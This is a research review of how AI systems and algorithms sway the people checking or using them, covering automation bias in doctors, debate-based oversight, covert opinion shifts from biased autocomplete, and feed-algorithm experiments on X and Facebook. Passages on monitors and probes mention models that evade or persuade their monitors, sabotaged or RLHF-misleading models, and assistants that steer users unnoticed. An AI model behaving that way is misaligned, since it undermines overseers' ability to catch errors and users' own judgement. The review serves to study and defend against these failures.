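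Experience seems to protect people mainly by giving them an answer of their own to compare with the system's. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested what doctors do when they have no such answer. In the first experiment, 105 doctors decided whether to give a new drug to each of 60 fictitious patients with a fictitious disease. An AI system had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and the rest as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, since in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The doctors learned the outcome after every decision.

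They gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating was 50 for both. Their own choices had helped to make the labels look correct. At those treatment rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 48% of the others, because more of the first group received the drug. To discover that the labels were wrong, a doctor had to compare the recovery rates of treated patients in the two groups.

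In the second experiment, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The 118 doctors still rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for one group and 47.2 for the other, when the right answer was zero for both. Immediate feedback may have helped the amateurs who predicted reoffending, but it didn't correct these doctors, who had more than ten years' experience on average.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that trusting the label could be reasonable when a doctor knows nothing else about a disease, and that clinicians normally have a patient's history to go on. This justifies the doctors' prescriptions better than their ratings, which they gave after seeing 60 outcomes. If experience helps by giving checkers an independent answer, it helps least when a system has knowledge that they lack. Doctors also gain this experience by practising without the system, and Bainbridge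 thought automation would deprive plant operators of that kind of practice.

### Explanations and sources

Having an AI system explain its answers does not always help the people checking them. Jackson and colleagues found 13 studies that measured whether such explanations improved doctors' performance. The explanations improved performance in five studies, made no difference in six and made it worse in two. In three studies, explanations made people more likely to accept wrong advice.

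In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues tested CORA, a system they built that searches medical texts and cites them in its answers. For each of 16 questions, 46 dermatology doctors answered alone, then read CORA's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

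The sources were generally a good guide to whether CORA was right. It was right on 92.9% of questions where most doctors found at least one supporting source, and on 65.8% of the rest. But sources sometimes seemed to support CORA's wrong answers. When that happened and the doctor's own answer was right, the doctor kept it only 8 times out of 23, compared with 23 times out of 25 when no source seemed to support CORA's wrong answer.

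These numbers are small, and the team didn't assign convincing sources at random. Doctors already persuaded by the wrong answer may have read the source more generously. Still, the pattern fits the idea that doctors treated a citation as a reason to stop checking. Doing so saves time in most cases but fails in the few where the source only appears to fit.

### Critiques and debates

Researchers have also tried using a second AI system to find faults in the first one's work. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which critiques written by a model helped people find flaws in summaries and code. The critiques also included flaws that weren't there, so people had to check them too.

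In a debate, two equally capable models argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. Researchers hope that each side will bring up what the other leaves out. They usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which one model argues for one answer and responds to the judge's questions. In the experiments that *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews, judges do better with debate than with consultancy if the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half of the time. When people played the consultant, many of the judges' errors came from the consultant obscuring relevant evidence that an opponent could have pointed out.

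Debate also has to work on people who already have an opinion. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested it on factual claims about COVID-19, using judges with either mainstream or sceptical views. With debate, human judges reached 70.1% accuracy, and AI judges that imitated particular kinds of people reached 78.5%. It isn't clear that AI judges are generally the better choice, though, because *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate improved people's judgements but not those of the weaker models.

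How much debate appears to help depends largely on what it is compared with. A judge who simply believes a consultant that is wrong half of the time will be right only 50% of the time. Real assistants are often far more accurate. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge who always agrees with it will be too, so debate helps only if it raises the judge's accuracy above 90%. Debate also hides which answer the model would have given by itself, a useful clue, because the judge sees one model arguing for each answer.

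*Confirmation bias* (2025) tested several forms of help for human judges against a demanding baseline, letting them freely consult an accurate model. Across two studies, the help gave no overall advantage. According to the paper, as of mid-2025 no published test was known in which any such method had beaten open consultation with human judges and a modern frontier model (one of the most capable available). A method that adds nothing on average could still be worth having if it caught rare, serious errors. In an earlier study cited in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, debate did best of the methods tried across four games, but every method succeeded less often as the system under supervision grew stronger.

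### When the helper makes the same mistakes

A second model is most useful if it catches the errors that people miss. Suppose a system makes 100 errors, a person misses 50 of them and the second model misses 20. If their misses are unrelated, about ten errors will go unnoticed. But if the second model misses only errors that the person also misses, 20 will go unnoticed.

The overlap could be large if the helper resembles the system it checks. The UK AI Security Institute has raised the risk that models from the same family may have similar blind spots, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). A model's reasoning can also persuade the monitor watching it. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the institute found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, in some respects faster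 than expected.

Using models from different families might reduce the overlap. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 doctors who had training in AI. They worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test. For each case, they were shown a traffic light and a score that averaged the ratings of three models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the accuracy information and the case-by-case signals together, so it can't show how much the traffic light contributed.

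Planted errors may also make such a helper look better than it is. The researchers had altered ChatGPT's recommendations themselves, so the three other models had little reason to make the same mistakes. They might well share a mistake that ChatGPT had made on its own, for example because all of them had learned from the same outdated textbook. Wen and colleagues found a similar problem with a probe, a small program that looks for signs of trouble in a model's internal activity. An earlier probe of this kind had been almost perfect at detecting flawed code from a model that researchers had deliberately sabotaged, but theirs did little better than guessing on the model that had become misleading through ordinary RLHF.

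## Experiments on influence that people do not notice

Opinions on questions such as the death penalty can't be marked right or wrong, so researchers test whether a system changed people's opinions by comparing people who used it with similar people who didn't. To find out what the users noticed, researchers also need to measure whether they saw that the system was biased and whether they think it influenced them. Both measurements are needed because someone can notice a bias but believe it didn't affect them, or believe a system changed their mind but consider it fair.

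In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About two-thirds had a writing assistant based on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, which suggested how to continue their sentences. For some participants, the researchers had secretly instructed the assistant to argue that social media is good, and for others that it is bad. Afterwards, everyone gave their own opinion in a survey. Those who had used the assistant also said whether its suggestions were "reasonable and balanced" and whether it had "inspired or changed" their thinking and argument.

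In the survey, 45% of people with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The effect on the posts was larger. People with either assistant were about twice as likely to argue its side. Among participants who already shared the assistant's opinion, 10% noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced and 34% thought it had affected their argument. Those who disagreed with it were more likely to notice the imbalance (30%) but less likely to think it had affected them (about 20%).

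### Autocomplete on contested issues

Much of the same team later ran two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people to test whether the effect extends to more divisive subjects and whether a warning prevents it (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*).

In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some wrote alone. Others saw AI suggestions of about 24 words that favoured testing, which they could accept by pressing tab. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments and then wrote without help. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that people who saw the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote alone. The list had a weaker effect,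 so new information can't fully explain the shift. But timing may account for some of the difference, because people read the list before writing, while the suggestions appeared as people were looking for something to say.

About 30% of participants who had the assistant accepted none of its words, and their opinions still shifted. They weren't a random sample, but Jakesch and colleagues had found that people who disagree with an assistant accept fewer of its suggestions. This group therefore probably started out further from the assistant's position, which would make a shift harder to detect.

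In the second experiment, the team recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. This gave the team a baseline, which user satisfaction scores don't provide. Participants who wrote with the assistant moved from their earlier opinions towards its position, while those who wrote without it did not move.

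Three-quarters of the people who saw the biased suggestions called them reasonable and balanced, according to Science News Explores' *Sneaky*. Most also denied that the assistant had influenced them. The researchers warned some participants of the bias beforehand and told others about it immediately afterwards. Neither measure reduced the shift, as Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. This surprised the team, because similar warnings have worked against misinformation.

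One possible reason is that a writer who has been warned knows which way the suggestions lean but not what she would have thought without them, so she doesn't know how far to correct her opinion, or whether it needs correcting at all.

Some warnings do work. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), people talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. ChatGPT was less persuasive when they had first read that its training data favoured the opposing party. That warning gave people a partisan reason to resist, and ChatGPT was openly arguing with them. Resistance isn't always an improvement, since the people who resisted kept a belief that most economists reject. Labelling an AI with a country of origin, however, had no detectable effect in *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026), in which 403 people moved towards the AI's position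 in conversation.

### Why writers feel in control

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with a biased AI assistant, and showed them a replay of their session during the interview. The writers felt in control because they could reject or edit any suggestion. But many had stopped working out their own views on social media and were instead deciding whether they agreed with the next suggestion. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits but accepted suggested criticisms because they "weren't wrong". Another denied being influenced and gave as the reason that they had rejected some suggestions.

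Suggestions can influence what people write about even when they reject them. One participant noticed that the assistant was "skewed in its agenda" and wrote counterarguments, but these still addressed the points it had raised. Across 1,291 writing sessions, the topics of the suggestions predicted the topics of the finished essays, even after the researchers accounted for text that people had accepted. However, the assistant was continuing what people had already begun to write, so some of the correlation may come from their writing influencing its suggestions.

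A few writers checked the suggestions less as they went on. Two described reading the first few in full and later pressing the tab key before they had finished reading the sentence.

### How a small bias grows

An AI system can be biased without anyone deliberately making it so. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) started with a small bias that people already have. Fifty participants saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each set was more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but participants answered "more sad" slightly more than half the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition program on these judgements and showed its answers to 50 new people. They also ran a parallel chain with people in place of the program.

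| Share of sets judged "more sad" (correct: 50%) | Chain with AI | Chain with people only |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 53% | 53% |
| Program or people who learned from the first group | 65% | 55% |
| New group, before seeing anyone else's answers | 50% | 51% |
| New group, while seeing those answers | 56% | 51% |

The last row counts only the judgements people made before they saw the other answer to the same set, so they weren't simply copying it. They had learned to see more sadness, and by the final round with the AI their share of sad judgements had reached 61%.

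The program exaggerated the bias because the judgements it learned from were unreliable. Suppose the labels are random, except that 53% of them say "sad". The faces don't help to predict such labels, so the best strategy is to answer "sad" every time and be right 53% of the time. The researchers trained a program on labels like these, and it always answered "sad". When they used accurate labels and switched only 3% of them, the program's bias stayed at 3%.

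People also gave more weight to answers they thought came from an AI. When they disagreed with an answer labelled as an AI's, they changed their own about 32% of the time, whether or not the label was true. If the answer they disagreed with was labelled as a person's, they changed their own 11% of the time when it came from a person and 17% when it came from the AI.

To study awareness, Glickman and Sharot gave 120 people a different task, estimating what percentage of a set of moving dots were moving to the right. Participants were paired in turn with three algorithms: one always correct, one about 25 points too high on average, and one with large random errors. With the biased algorithm, people's own estimates went from 0.6 points too high on average to 2.7. With the accurate one, their average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. Participants said that the accurate algorithm had influenced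 them more than the biased one, although Glickman and Sharot calculated that the two effects were equally large.

This finding shows only that participants ranked one influence below another, not that they were unaware of any influence. The claim that the two influences were equal depends on how one converts a pull to the right and a drop in error to a common scale. The pull was small compared with the algorithm's own bias, though it averaged 5.0 points in a follow-up with 50 people who worked for longer and only with the biased algorithm.

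A third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When asked for pictures of financial managers, it produced white men 85% of the time. Participants picked a white man as the most likely financial manager in 32% of trials before seeing such pictures and in 38% afterwards. The rate did not rise among people who saw abstract patterns instead. The same effect could influence decisions about real candidates. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) describes hiring experiments in which people working with a moderately biased system reproduced its racial preferences almost exactly. If developers then train the next model on those decisions, it would learn the same preferences and pass them on to its users.

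### Search results and spoken answers

The largest effects in this field come from Robert Epstein's group, which studies search engines and voice assistants. In one experiment from *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (Epstein, Lee and colleagues, 2022), 1,138 Americans read short biographies of the two main candidates in Australia's 2019 election and said whom they would vote for. They then questioned a simulated Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, and chose again. Some heard that Scott Morrison wanted closer ties with the United States while Bill Shorten wanted more trade with Russia and China. Others heard the same answer with the names swapped.

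The group's main measure is

shift = (votes for the favoured candidate afterwards − votes before) / votes before

If 50 of 100 people choose a candidate at first and 72 do so later, the shift is 44%, although the candidate has gained only 22 supporters.

| Answers heard | Shift in votes | People who reported bias |
|---|---|---|
| One | 43.8% | 4.9% |
| Four, all on one side | 59.5% | 23.5% |
| Four, one of them for the other side | 59.2% | 5.1% |
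| Six, all on one side | 65.8% | 40.7% |
| Six, one of them for the other side | 50.0% | 7.1% |

People who heard more answers had more chances to spot a pattern, and far more of them did. But a single answer for the other side hid the pattern from most people, and in the groups that heard four answers, it barely reduced the effect.

These shifts are weak evidence of how a real election would go. Participants rated their familiarity with the candidates at just over 1 on a scale from 1 to 10, so a single answer made up a large part of what they knew. Someone who wants a pro-American candidate and hears that only one is available has good reason to choose him. The problem was the false information, which participants had no way to check. They also voted again immediately, before any opponent, journalist or friend could reply.

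The group's own experiments show how much familiarity with the candidates matters. Biased search results about Australian candidates produced a shift of 44.1%. In *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, Epstein, Newland and Tang (2025) report a similar search experiment from May 2016 about Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton, whom participants rated at about 8 for familiarity. The shift after one search was 14.3%, or about seven people in 100 if they had started evenly divided, although all of these participants had said they hadn't yet decided how to vote.

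Epstein and colleagues argue that experiments with a single exposure understate the danger, because a real search engine could show people slanted results hundreds of times. In the Trump–Clinton experiment, the shift rose to 22.6% after three searches. But all three favored the same candidate and took place in one session, with nothing in between to shift opinions back. The experiment also wasn't preregistered.

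Biased search results can also shift opinions on subjects other than elections. In *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, Epstein and Li (2024) found shifts of 18% to 31% in opinions on artificial intelligence, fracking and the origins of homosexuality among people who had said they held no strong views. In the experiment on artificial intelligence, 38% of those who saw biased results noticed the bias.

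Noticing bias didn't reliably protect people from it. In the search experiment with Australian candidates, those who reported bias shifted by 69% and the others by 40%. After four one-sided answers from the voice assistant, the order reversed, with those who reported bias shifting by 22% and the others by 75%. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people trust search rankings so much that they take a slant as a sign of which candidate is better. A simpler explanation is possible because participants weren't randomly assigned to notice the bias. People who read more of the slanted pages may have been both more likely to see the slant and more affected by it.

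### Do the denials show that people were unaware?

The reported level of awareness depends heavily on the question. Epstein's group asked whether anything had "bothered" participants and searched their replies for words such as "biased" or "slanted", because asking about bias directly might have suggested the answer. This method misses anyone who noticed the slant but didn't mind it. Jakesch and colleagues asked about reasonableness and balance in a single question, so participants who found the arguments reasonable but unbalanced had no accurate answer to choose.

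A more basic problem is that researchers can't tell from an average shift which participants changed their views. In the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, the share who called social media good rose by ten percentage points, which could happen if only ten people in 100 changed their answer. At least 20 in 100 said that the assistant had affected their thinking or argument, so many of those who denied it may have been right. Similarly, an average move of half a point could mean that half of the participants moved by one point and the rest didn't move.

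A stronger test is to check whether people who deny any influence shifted, on average, from opinions they had recorded earlier. If they did and a control group didn't, at least some of the denials are wrong. The design of the second experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues allows this check. The check would still not identify which individuals were mistaken, since anyone's opinion can drift a little in a few weeks.

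People also misjudge influences that have nothing to do with AI. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The prices swayed both groups' valuations about equally. The students admitted this, while the agents largely insisted that they had relied on the property and their professional judgement.

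So it isn't clear that influence from an AI is harder to notice than influence from a newspaper or a colleague. Glickman and Sharot compared people with AI as sources of bias, but they asked about perceived influence only in the dots task, where every adviser was an algorithm. Jakesch and colleagues had no group that wrote with a biased human partner. Their experiments do show that an assistant can shift opinions while most of its users consider it fair. That matters for a system that millions of people use, even if a human co-author's influence would be just as hard to notice.

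People are more willing to report an influence when the conversation is openly about their opinions. *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes an experiment with 4,088 Americans, in which about 44% of those who discussed policy questions with an AI model said that it had changed their views. The average changes resembled those in earlier polls in which people deliberated with one another. Such influence may be welcome, and these participants at least knew they had been in a discussion, whereas someone who accepts half a sentence from an autocomplete tool is thinking about finishing an email.

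### How long it lasts, and whether expertise helps

None of these experiments shows whether the changes last. Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured opinions shortly after the writing task, and Glickman and Sharot list persistence as an open question. A half-point shift that disappears overnight would matter mainly to someone about to vote or make another decision. But people use autocomplete every day, so even a short-lived effect might be renewed before it fades. They might also get used to the suggestions and stop responding. Testing these possibilities would take repeated measurements over months. Field experiments, such as one on the feed of the social network X, can follow people for longer than a single session.

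The evidence on expertise is equally limited. The estate agents' experience didn't protect them, and it seems to have helped them explain more convincingly why they needed no protection. Knowledge of AI may not help either. Requarth reports that when people solved law school admission puzzles with ChatGPT, those who knew more about AI were more confident about their results but judged them less accurately. However, judging one's own performance isn't the same as detecting a change in one's opinions.

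An expert can often recognise a false statement in her own field, but automated tools can mislead even very skilled people. Requarth cites a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled became worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used an automated detection tool. He argues that even an expert who catches every false statement may not notice a change in which questions seem worth asking. A neuroscientist he describes has AI comment on her grant proposals and isn't worried, because her mind is "active" while she reads the comments. The writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed gave a similar reason for feeling in control. Requarth knows of no study that has followed scientists using AI in their own field to see whether their thinking shifts. He allows that scientific training might make them harder to influence than the people in these experiments.

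## Field studies of recommender systems and chat assistants

Field studies examine how people use real feeds and chatbots in daily life. They can detect effects that take weeks to build, but the causes are often harder to identify than in a laboratory.

### Knowing that a system is there

People can't ask how a system affects them if they don't know it exists. When Eslami and colleagues interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois, 25 (62.5%) believed their feed contained everything their friends posted. If they missed a story, they thought they had scrolled too fast or visited too rarely. Some instead wrongly concluded that their friends had left Facebook or chosen not to share things with them.

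The other 15 knew about the filter, and only three of them had learned of it from the news or other people. Twelve had compared how often different friends appeared. One had more than 900 friends and felt that only about 30 showed up. Seven reasoned that so many friends must post more than anyone could read, so the posts had to be filtered.

Whether people knew about the filter was unrelated to how long they had used Facebook or what share of posts it hid from them, but it was related to what they did on the site. None of the six who had never adjusted their feed's settings knew about the filter, while all seven who managed a page or group did. Facebook showed page managers how many people each post reached, which ordinary users couldn't see. Eslami and colleagues concluded that seeing a filter's output isn't enough to reveal the filter. The sample was small, though, and some of the link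 could exist because people who already knew about the filter had a reason to look for its settings.

These interviews are now dated. In a survey reported in *As Facebook Explains Itself to Congress* (Meyer, 2018), 53% of American adults who used Facebook said they did not understand well why certain posts appeared in their feed. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, reports in its *Adults media use and attitudes report 2025* (2025) that awareness of recommendation algorithms has since risen in Britain. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026. In that survey, 96% knew at least a little about AI, and about half had heard a lot about it, up from 26% in 2022.

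People are less sure where they encounter AI. In the same survey, 60% said they read the AI summaries that appear above search results, and another 10% didn't know whether they did. Gallup surveyed nearly 4,000 American adults in late 2024. Maese's *Americans Use AI in Everyday Products Without Realizing It* reports that 36% said they had used a product with AI in the past week, although 99% had used at least one of six common kinds of product that Gallup counts as AI-enabled.

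Gallup's list includes weather forecasts and online shops, so many of these people may simply have defined AI more narrowly. But 35% of those who said they had used no AI product had used a voice assistant such as Siri or Alexa that week, which is a better sign of real unawareness.

People can also know that a feed is ranked without knowing how the ranking affects them. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) found that people favoured higher-ranked posts, and suggests that they may not consciously recognise rank as an influence. It also cites a survey in which 44% of YouTube users did not know that the "Not interested" button was meant to change their recommendations. To find out how a feed affects its users, researchers have to change it for some of them and not for others.

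### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, users of X, formerly Twitter, could choose between two feeds. One showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The other, the default, used an algorithm that added posts from accounts they didn't follow and reordered the rest. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active American users to one feed or the other that summer and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. They worked without X's help, and 4,965 people completed the study.

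Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed and 24% used the chronological one. The researchers could therefore measure the effects of switching the algorithm on for people who had been doing without it and switching it off for people who were used to it. In both cases, they compared people who switched with similar people who kept their original feed.

| Outcome at the end | Stayed chronological | Algorithm switched on | Stayed algorithmic | Algorithm switched off |
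|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to Republican issues | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Finds the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Unfavourable to Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follows a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Turning on the algorithm raised the priority people gave to issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime, by 4.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 8.7). An index combining all the questions on policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction (interval 0.04 to 0.21). A shift of that size would move someone from the middle of the group to a position more conservative than about 55% of it.

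Switching the algorithm off changed none of the measured political attitudes. The combined index moved 0.02 standard deviations in the conservative direction, which is well within chance. This comparison involved about 3,760 people, three times as many as the one that did find an effect, so a lack of data doesn't explain the result. Neither switching the algorithm on nor switching it off changed which party people identified with or how they felt about the other side.

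Some participants ran a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their algorithmic and chronological feeds. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, while the share of liberal posts hardly differed. The algorithmic feed had a smaller share of posts from news organisations (11.3%, compared with 26.7% in the chronological feed) and more posts from political activists.

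Switching the algorithm on also made people more likely to start following conservative activists. At the end of the study, Gauthier and colleagues found that these people's *chronological* feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. People who switched the algorithm off kept following the accounts they already followed.

### What a test with the off switch misses

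Suppose that part of an algorithm's effect, L, lasts after the algorithm is gone, and the rest, T, disappears with it. Then

effect of switching on = L + T

effect of switching off = −T

A test that only switches the algorithm off can't detect its lasting effect, L, however large it is. On X, switching the algorithm on moved the index by 0.12 and switching it off moved the index by roughly zero, so on this simple model nearly all of the effect was lasting. For example, a user who follows an activist because the algorithm showed her one of his posts will still see his posts after she switches to a chronological feed.

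A natural way to test a recommender is to switch it off for some of its existing users. A company that did this could miss a lasting political effect and honestly report that there was none. To find such an effect, it would have to vary the system for people who haven't used it yet, or have a record of what its users thought before they joined.

Users who try to check for themselves have the same difficulty. After learning that Facebook filtered their feeds, some of Eslami and colleagues' participants turned to its "Most Recent" setting to get an unfiltered one. On X, a chronological feed would still have reflected what the algorithm had shown them earlier, even though it would have looked unfiltered.

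The difference between the effects of turning the algorithm on and turning it off could have other explanations. Gauthier and colleagues assigned feeds at random, but participants had chosen their own feeds before the study. Those who had picked the chronological feed were slightly older, more often college-educated and more likely to use X for news. Adjusting for such differences didn't change the results. But these users may also have differed in ways that nobody measured, such as their desire for control, and may have reacted more strongly to the algorithm for that reason. The researchers accept that they can't rule this out.

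Another difficulty is that many of the chronological users had probably seen the algorithmic feed before, since it was the default. If the first exposure had a permanent effect, a second one shouldn't have added much. Perhaps the effects do fade, but over more than seven weeks. Or the algorithm may have changed since these users last saw it, as Elon Musk had bought the company in the meantime. Either explanation would limit how long the effects can be said to last.

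The results also depend on the platform and the period. The changes in views appear to come mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved, but the sample was too small to test this difference reliably. An algorithm that promoted both sides equally might shift different people in opposite directions and leave the average view unchanged.

### Rereading the Meta experiments

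The best-known earlier experiment on feed algorithms had found no political effect. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual algorithmic feeds to chronological ones during the 2020 American election. Academics collaborated on the study with Meta, which owns both platforms.

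Guess and colleagues report that the change greatly reduced the time people spent on the platforms. People also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Yet the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes. The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* reports that two related experiments didn't change attitudes either. One reduced content from like-minded sources, and the other removed reshared posts.

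Garcia (2023) wrote in a commentary, *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, that the results expose the limits of changing feed algorithms as a way to make people less polarised. That conclusion still stands. The experiment is good evidence that if a government ordered Facebook to switch to chronological feeds, its users' politics would not change soon afterwards. But it is much weaker evidence that the algorithm had never affected them, because participants started with the algorithm on, as they did in the half of the X experiment that also found no effect.

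Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the same mechanism could explain both results, because Facebook users may have kept seeing posts from accounts that the algorithm had once led them to follow. They point to experiments in which people left Facebook and so lost those posts too. Leaving in 2018 reduced political polarisation, and leaving during the 2020 election reduced reported support for Trump, though by too little to meet the threshold that the researchers had set in advance. These results fit that explanation, but they would look the same if seeing posts on social media affected people's politics regardless of the order of the posts.

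The Meta result also has simpler explanations. Facebook's algorithm may have had no political effect. Much of a Facebook feed comes from friends and relatives whom people would have added anyway, so its algorithm influences whom they follow less than X's does. The changes in content may also have offset each other, with less incivility on Facebook but more material from untrustworthy sources. Feelings about the parties may also be too firm to change within one campaign, since they didn't change on X even when the algorithm was switched on.

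Meta's algorithm may also have differed from its usual state during the study. Writing about such research in general, Gauthier and colleagues note that platforms can change their algorithms during a study without telling the researchers. Experiments on individuals also cannot measure how an algorithm affects everyone at once. If politicians and newspapers have learned to write posts that the algorithm promotes, users with a chronological feed will read those posts too.

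To choose between these explanations, researchers would need an experiment that switches the algorithm on for people who have been using Facebook without it. Until someone runs one, the 2020 result can't show whether the algorithm changed users' politics in earlier years.

### A change that participants did not report

The people in the X experiment knew which feed they were using, but in another experiment on X, researchers altered people's feeds without telling them how. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recruited Democrats and Republicans who agreed to install a browser extension and use X through it for ten days in the summer of 2024 (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024, later published in *Science*).

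For the first three days, the extension changed nothing. After that, it sent each batch of posts to a language model, which checked the political ones for eight kinds of content, such as dislike of the other party's supporters or support for political violence. Posts with at least four of the eight counted as hostile. In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feeds of a randomly chosen half. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts to the feeds of about half. The other participants saw their ordinary feeds, with the same delay of about three seconds when the feed first loaded.

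Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended 2.1 points warmer than the comparison group (interval 0.2 to 4.1), and those who saw more ended 2.5 points colder (interval 0.2 to 4.8). Piccardi and colleagues equate each shift with at least three years of change in American partisans' feelings towards each other. In short surveys inside the feed, participants who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness, and those who saw more reported more, but these differences had faded by the final survey.

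Afterwards, the researchers asked whether the extension had affected people's experience on X in any way. Overall, 74.2% said they had noticed no effect. That figure alone would mean little, because a quarter of participants did report something. What matters is that people with altered feeds reported effects about as often as people whose feeds the extension had left alone:

| Experiment | Noticed no effect, feed altered | Noticed no effect, feed unaltered |
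|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | 73.4% | 76.4% |
| More hostile posts | 72.9% | 73.7% |

A few people (4.1%) noticed more political posts, but they were spread evenly across the groups, and the approaching election was probably the reason. The researchers also trained a program to guess from people's comments whether their feeds had changed, but it did no better than chance.

For people in the treated half of the first experiment, the share of posts that were hostile fell from about one in ten to about one in a hundred, and they didn't remark on it. Like the Facebook users who never missed their friends' posts, they had nothing on the screen to show them what was gone.

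The question was about the extension, not people's feelings, so the answers can't show whether anyone noticed feeling warmer towards the other party. An average change of two points on a 100-point scale is probably too small to notice in oneself. X's usual measurements would not have revealed the change, because time on the site, reposts and likes did not change significantly in either experiment.

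These results limit the lesson about off switches, because removing hostile posts is a kind of switching off and it had an effect within a week. Reducing and increasing exposure to hostile posts had effects of similar size, as one would expect if feelings depend mostly on what people have just been reading. This comparison is rough, because the extension cut exposure by 91% in one experiment and raised it by only 23% in the other. An off switch can therefore reveal effects that need constant renewal, but it misses effects that persist because the system has changed something that stays in place, such as the list of accounts a person follows. Piccardi and colleagues took their last measurement the day after the experiment ended, so how quickly the warmer or colder feelings wore off is unknown.

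### Reading 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) was a much larger, observational study of a chat assistant. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude on its consumer website during one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't match their values. Their example is a woman deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure her into putting economic needs first when she doesn't believe they should come first. Or she might know the facts and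 what she values but, short of time, submit a comment drafted by the assistant that misstates her view.

Disempowerment is narrower than steering, because a chatbot that talks someone out of a false belief has steered them without disempowering them. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself either. By this definition, a sailor who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS is no worse off.

Transcripts rarely reveal what a person truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Another rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each of the three kinds of disempowerment. The rating for beliefs was severe if the assistant confirmed a delusion or gave the user fabricated information, and the rating for values or actions was severe if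 the user left moral judgements or decisions entirely to the assistant.

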